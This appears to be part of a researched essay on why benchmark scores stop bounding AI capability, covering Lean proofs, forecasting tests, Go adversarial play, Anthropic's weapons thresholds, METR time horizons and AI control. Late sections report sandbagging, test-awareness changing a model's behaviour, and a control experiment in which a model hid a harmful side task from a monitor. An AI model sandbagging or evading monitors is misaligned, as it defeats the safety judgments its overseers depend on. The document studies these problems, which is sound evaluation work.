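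Requiring a Lean proof can also hide a model's mathematical ability. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could therefore solve one of the 68 problems but reach its spending limit before formalising the solution. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

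Formalising proofs may soon become a smaller obstacle. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Claude was following a published account from 1995, so this shows skill at formalising more than at discovery.

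The benchmark is also ageing already because its problems are being solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Every model tested by then had training data that ended before the first solution appeared. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before their training data ends, which could reduce the set to 51. But this removes the problems that AI has found easiest, so scores on the rest will tend towards zero, where it is hardest to tell systems apart.

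A correct solution may also contain little that is new. Bloom writes in the commentary on Open Problems that AI had so far made progress with existing techniques, often combined in unexpected ways, and that the big question was whether it could develop new ones. Experts have to read the solutions to answer that. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, for instance, seem on a first reading to contain three distinct arguments. Mathematicians can also be certain that a proof is correct long before anyone understands it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of AI, is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

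Some mathematicians object to using open problems as tests at all. After OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter warning that this practice could close off lines of research too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Hindustan Times reports that more than 8,000 colleagues have signed it.

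Formal proof can be used outside pure mathematics, for example to show that software meets a precise specification. It doesn't extend to medicine or law, because nobody can write "this is the best treatment for this patient" as a statement that Lean can check.

### Consistency checks

When no program can check an answer, evaluators can ask several questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Suppose a system puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 55%. The two should add up to 100% but come to 115%, so even an evaluator who knows nothing about the weather can tell that at least one of them is wrong by 7.5 points or more.

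In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using consistency checks on systems whose decisions people are not good enough to grade. They tried them on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgements. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. In the legal test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's record. The researchers didn't need to know the best move or the right bail decision to see that the systems had made mistakes.

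The testers still had to know which answers should agree. For example, a chess position and its left-right mirror image are equivalent only if neither side can still castle. In law or medicine, an expert has to say which changes to a case should not change the answer, and experts may disagree.

A consistency check can show that a system is wrong somewhere, but usually not which answer is at fault. Passing proves little, since a system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will always give a claim and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Answers can also be consistent and all wrong. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new type of drug could strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects on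 breathing and the heart. It answered no. When asked whether researchers would show that the drug did not strengthen pain relief, it answered yes. The two answers were consistent, but the drug did strengthen pain relief.

### Forecasts that later events settle

Evaluators can grade a forecast even if nobody knew the answer when the system made it, but they normally have to wait for the outcome. Wu and colleagues avoided most of the wait by asking about events that happened after a model's training data ended but before the test. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Its questions are whether an advance will happen by a given date, which method will achieve it, how the model would go about it, and when the result will become public.

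GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. Guessing whether an advance would happen would be right 50% of the time, but GPT-5.4 scored only 49% on that question, and none of the six models exceeded 53%. Recognising a promising method is evidently easier than predicting whether it will work in time.

The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias in the models, but their choice of events could produce the same pattern. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, so a sensible forecaster predicts five years. If a test includes only advances that came in the first year, the forecaster's predictions will be about four and a half years late on average, even though the forecaster judged the odds correctly. CUSP includes only advances that had happened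 by March 2026, so some of the models' apparent lateness may come from this selection.

In a comparison on 100 advances in AI, people scored 73% at predicting whether an advance would happen, while GPT-4o scored 52.5% with the same background material. Many of the advances had already happened when the researchers recruited the participants. The researchers asked participants to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half remembered a result. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the comparison doesn't show how people would do against current systems.

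Forecasting tests can still contain bad questions. In CUSP, an AI reviewer checked each question, and people then reviewed the questions for a sample of 200 advances. They agreed with its approval for 86% of the multiple-choice questions, which leaves about one in seven in doubt. Faulty questions limit scores just as a faulty answer key does.

CUSP also includes questions about future events, which are less vulnerable to leaks. One question was when an AI agent would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. The record in April 2026 was 79.6%, and a model reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the tested models had predicted. Until the outcomes are known, Wu and colleagues use such questions only to study how consistent and confident the models are, and how much they agree.

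One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If rain falls after a 70% forecast, the true chance could have been 70% or 90%. A common scoring method penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. That difference would reach twice its standard error after about 84 independent events.

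With enough questions whose outcomes are known, evaluators can show that a system forecasts better than any group of experts, since the experts don't supply the answers. This works in any field with clear outcomes, including economics and much of medicine. It works less well for advice. If a doctor follows a system's treatment plan, we see how the patient does, but not how the same patient would have done on a different plan. Comparing the plans fairly would take a randomised trial.

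### Head-to-head play

The rules of a game decide who wins, so players can be ranked without anyone having to know the best move in any position. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. The next year, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

Rating systems such as Elo, which is used in chess, turn results like these into a single scale by assuming that odds multiply. The first match suggests odds of about 4 to 1 for AlphaGo over Lee, though five games is a small sample. A hundred straight wins make it likely that AlphaGo Zero wins at least 97% of its games against AlphaGo, or odds of 32 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 128 to 1 for AlphaGo Zero over Lee, which means Lee would be expected to win fewer than one game in a hundred. The scale has no upper limit, because a stronger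 program can always beat the current best.

The ranking depends on the opponents, however. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It didn't play Go well in general, but it had learned to lead KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts then learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat superhuman Go programs. KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents had shown that it was stronger than they were, but not that its moves were sound.

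Head-to-head play can show that one system beats another, and by how much, but the winner may still make poor moves that its opponents fail to punish. The method suits activities where rules or events decide the winner, such as games and some contests between attackers and defenders in computer security. Most professional work has no opponent. A debate does, but someone has to judge who won, which brings back the problems of expert grading.

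## What these limits do to safety decisions

Developers also use capability tests to decide how carefully to guard a new model. A model that completes a dangerous task evidently has the ability to do it. In a *rule-out test*, a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, and the developer may conclude that it needs no extra safeguards. Most of Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risk are of this kind, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released with the model.

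Suppose a developer has tasks at six levels of difficulty. A model that passes the first four levels and fails the rest is probably around level four. Passing all six sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, so the model could be at level six or far above it. Once a model passes a rule-out test, the developer can therefore no longer use that test to rule out danger, though passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

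When a model succeeds at a task, it shows that it has the necessary skill, even if it has saturated older tests of that skill. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic limited access to a small number of partners as a result.

Errors in an answer key lower a capable model's score, so a rule-out test can clear a model it should flag. If a biology benchmark had as high an error rate as HLE seems to have, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 75%. A developer who set the threshold at 80% would then clear that model. Setting the threshold at the experts' own score largely avoids this problem, because the errors lower the experts' score as well as the model's.

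### Tests that no longer rule anything out

The table compares some of Anthropic's thresholds with the results it reported for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Mythos Preview in April.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% (experts' average) | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
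| Second suite of AI research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Critical failures in a virology protocol written with the model's help | Under 1.8 of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Only the first row is strictly an expert-written question set, and both models scored more than twice the experts' average on it. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had largely saturated its automated biology tests for the higher of its two weapons thresholds. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on another set of biology questions, while a preliminary group of biologists with PhDs scored 14%. Anthropic didn't know what score on that set should count as dangerous, so it had never relied on the set as strong evidence that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

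The company also reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model solved nearly every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. "Saturated" seems too strong for CyberGym, where the model succeeded 66% of the time on a single attempt, leaving room for stronger models to score higher. But staff had also seen the model do things that neither test measures.

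Anthropic had no chemistry question set for its models to saturate. It ran no chemical-risk tests of its own on Opus 4.6, and for Mythos Preview it asked two specialists in defence against chemical weapons to probe the model.

### Red-teaming, trials and precaution

In *expert red-teaming*, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. More than a dozen tried this with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. If a third of the experts had given it a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign that the model might be able to help create novel weapons.

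An expert can award a 4 only if they recognise the insight, so this method has the same weakness as expert grading. Experts can also be too generous. Several found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least, and one warned that this might be partly because they couldn't spot its mistakes there.

An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would guarantee failure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

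Anthropic's earlier threshold was 4.5, which Mythos Preview would have crossed. Anthropic published the stricter figure in February, before Mythos Preview's results, and explained that it better reflected how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a laboratory. There is no sign that Anthropic moved the threshold to clear this model, but the conclusion depended on the change.

Small trials are also noisy. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6, although Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the virology questions. The difference in errors could be due to the extra day the Opus 4.5 group had (four instead of three), or to chance, since each group had about ten people.

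To judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, the company surveyed 16 of its technical staff. Five answered that it could, either already or with three months of work on its tools. When the company contacted those five again, they had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as none out of 16. It doesn't mention contacting the eleven who had said no, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it.

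Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. No test could settle the question, but Anthropic applied filters and access controls as a precaution. This is sensible when tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's ability, because the safeguards don't depend on knowing its exact level, though they do have to work against a model whose limits are unknown.

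Anthropic cleared some later models by comparing them with models it had already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model didn't advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the original assessment, and those assessments were becoming less certain for the strongest models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called its conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

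Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards in detail, agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6. But in *Claude Opus 4.6* he argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

### "At least 16 hours"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Two months later, it tested an early version of Mythos Preview, whose time horizon was already at the edge of the new range.

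The Decoder reports METR's horizon estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. A model that solved all five could still have a true success rate as low as 57% on such tasks, and there would be no direct evidence of how it performs on tasks of 50 or 100 hours. Horizons are doubling about every four months, so the two ends of the interval are nearly a year of progress apart.

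Even the lower end of such an estimate depends on modelling choices. METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives to its own choices would lower its recent estimates for a 50% success rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts from these horizons overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than test tasks with a clear pass or fail. A model can therefore exceed the range of a test and still do poorly at the job the test was meant to represent.

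In November, METR released a new version of its task collection, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new collection includes much longer tasks, but METR only estimated how long these would take people.

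The clearest remaining failures are on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures can still help set an upper bound, but only as far as METR's staff can recognise a good evaluation or argument.

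METR also looked beyond tests when it studied AI research. From August to October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their finding that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of progress because of AI. The central estimate is just below that, and the interval extends well above it.

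In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up.

### Whether abilities are easier to verify than motives

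Some safety researchers believe that people can verify an AI system's abilities more easily than its motives. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research have developed an approach based on this difference, called AI control. They assume that a model may be working against its developers, and test whether it could get past the safeguards if it tried.

A model that writes a correct formal proof or a working program has demonstrated the ability to do so, whatever its motives. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good motives, because a model with bad motives could also behave well while people are watching.

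An experiment on Opus 4.6 gives this some support. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation. Suppressing one of these patterns made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased its rate of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. But suppressing such patterns did not significantly change its scores on two multiple-choice biology tests. Whether the model treated the situation as a test seemed to affect the measure of behaviour but not the measure of ability.

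The company points out that noticing a test may simply be part of how the model recognises an attempt at misuse. The biology tests were separate from the ones the company uses for weapons thresholds, so the result doesn't rule out the same effect on those scores.

The first argument against the claim is that a model could *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. A model that produces a valid proof must have the skill to do so, but it can hide that skill by giving wrong answers. Anthropic treats a score below 0.50 on its long virology tasks as ruling out concern, so a model capable of 0.90 would only have to lose a little under half its marks on purpose. On a hard question set, deliberate mistakes can look like ordinary ones.

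Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. An AI grader flagged suspicious transcripts, and the researchers who reviewed them found no explicit cases. If the grader would have caught every case, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. But the grader could only look for signs visible in the text.

The researchers also looked for abilities that seemed to disappear during training by comparing successive versions of the model on about 200 tasks. Scores dropped markedly on eight. The researchers attributed six of the drops to causes such as refusals or behavioural quirks. They could not fully explain the other two, both in the weapons tests, but thought them probably harmless. This check would miss a model that had underperformed from the start, and the company acknowledges that subtle sandbagging the model never mentions "could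 easily go undetected".

Control tests face the same difficulty. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in 46% when it had a hidden place to plan. Either figure bounds the risk only if the model was trying to succeed. The 46% result is some evidence that it was, at least when it could plan in hiding.

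Concluding that a model can't do something requires assuming that it tried. Anthropic made a similar assumption about motives when it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own tests. It considered the risk small because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

When the company's tests of AI research ability could no longer rule anything out, it committed to reports on the risk of sabotage, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". These reports examine what a model might do and which safeguards would stop it. In that case, at least, arguing from a model's motives and the safeguards around it looked more practical than proving that the model lacked an ability.

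Benchmark scores are relevant only to the part of the claim about abilities. For weak models, they are evidence of both what a model can do and what it can't, because a model that keeps failing questions well within experts' reach probably can't do expert work. As models overtake the experts, correct answers remain convincing evidence of ability, but the scores no longer set an upper limit on it, and developers need that limit to justify leaving safeguards off. Benchmarks provide almost no evidence about motives, since a right answer earns the same point whatever the reason for giving it.

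Evidence about motives is similarly asymmetric, because one serious incident can show that a model will sometimes behave badly, but no number of uneventful tests can show that it never will. Anthropic has raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said it had become less certain after models misbehaved during cyber evaluations.
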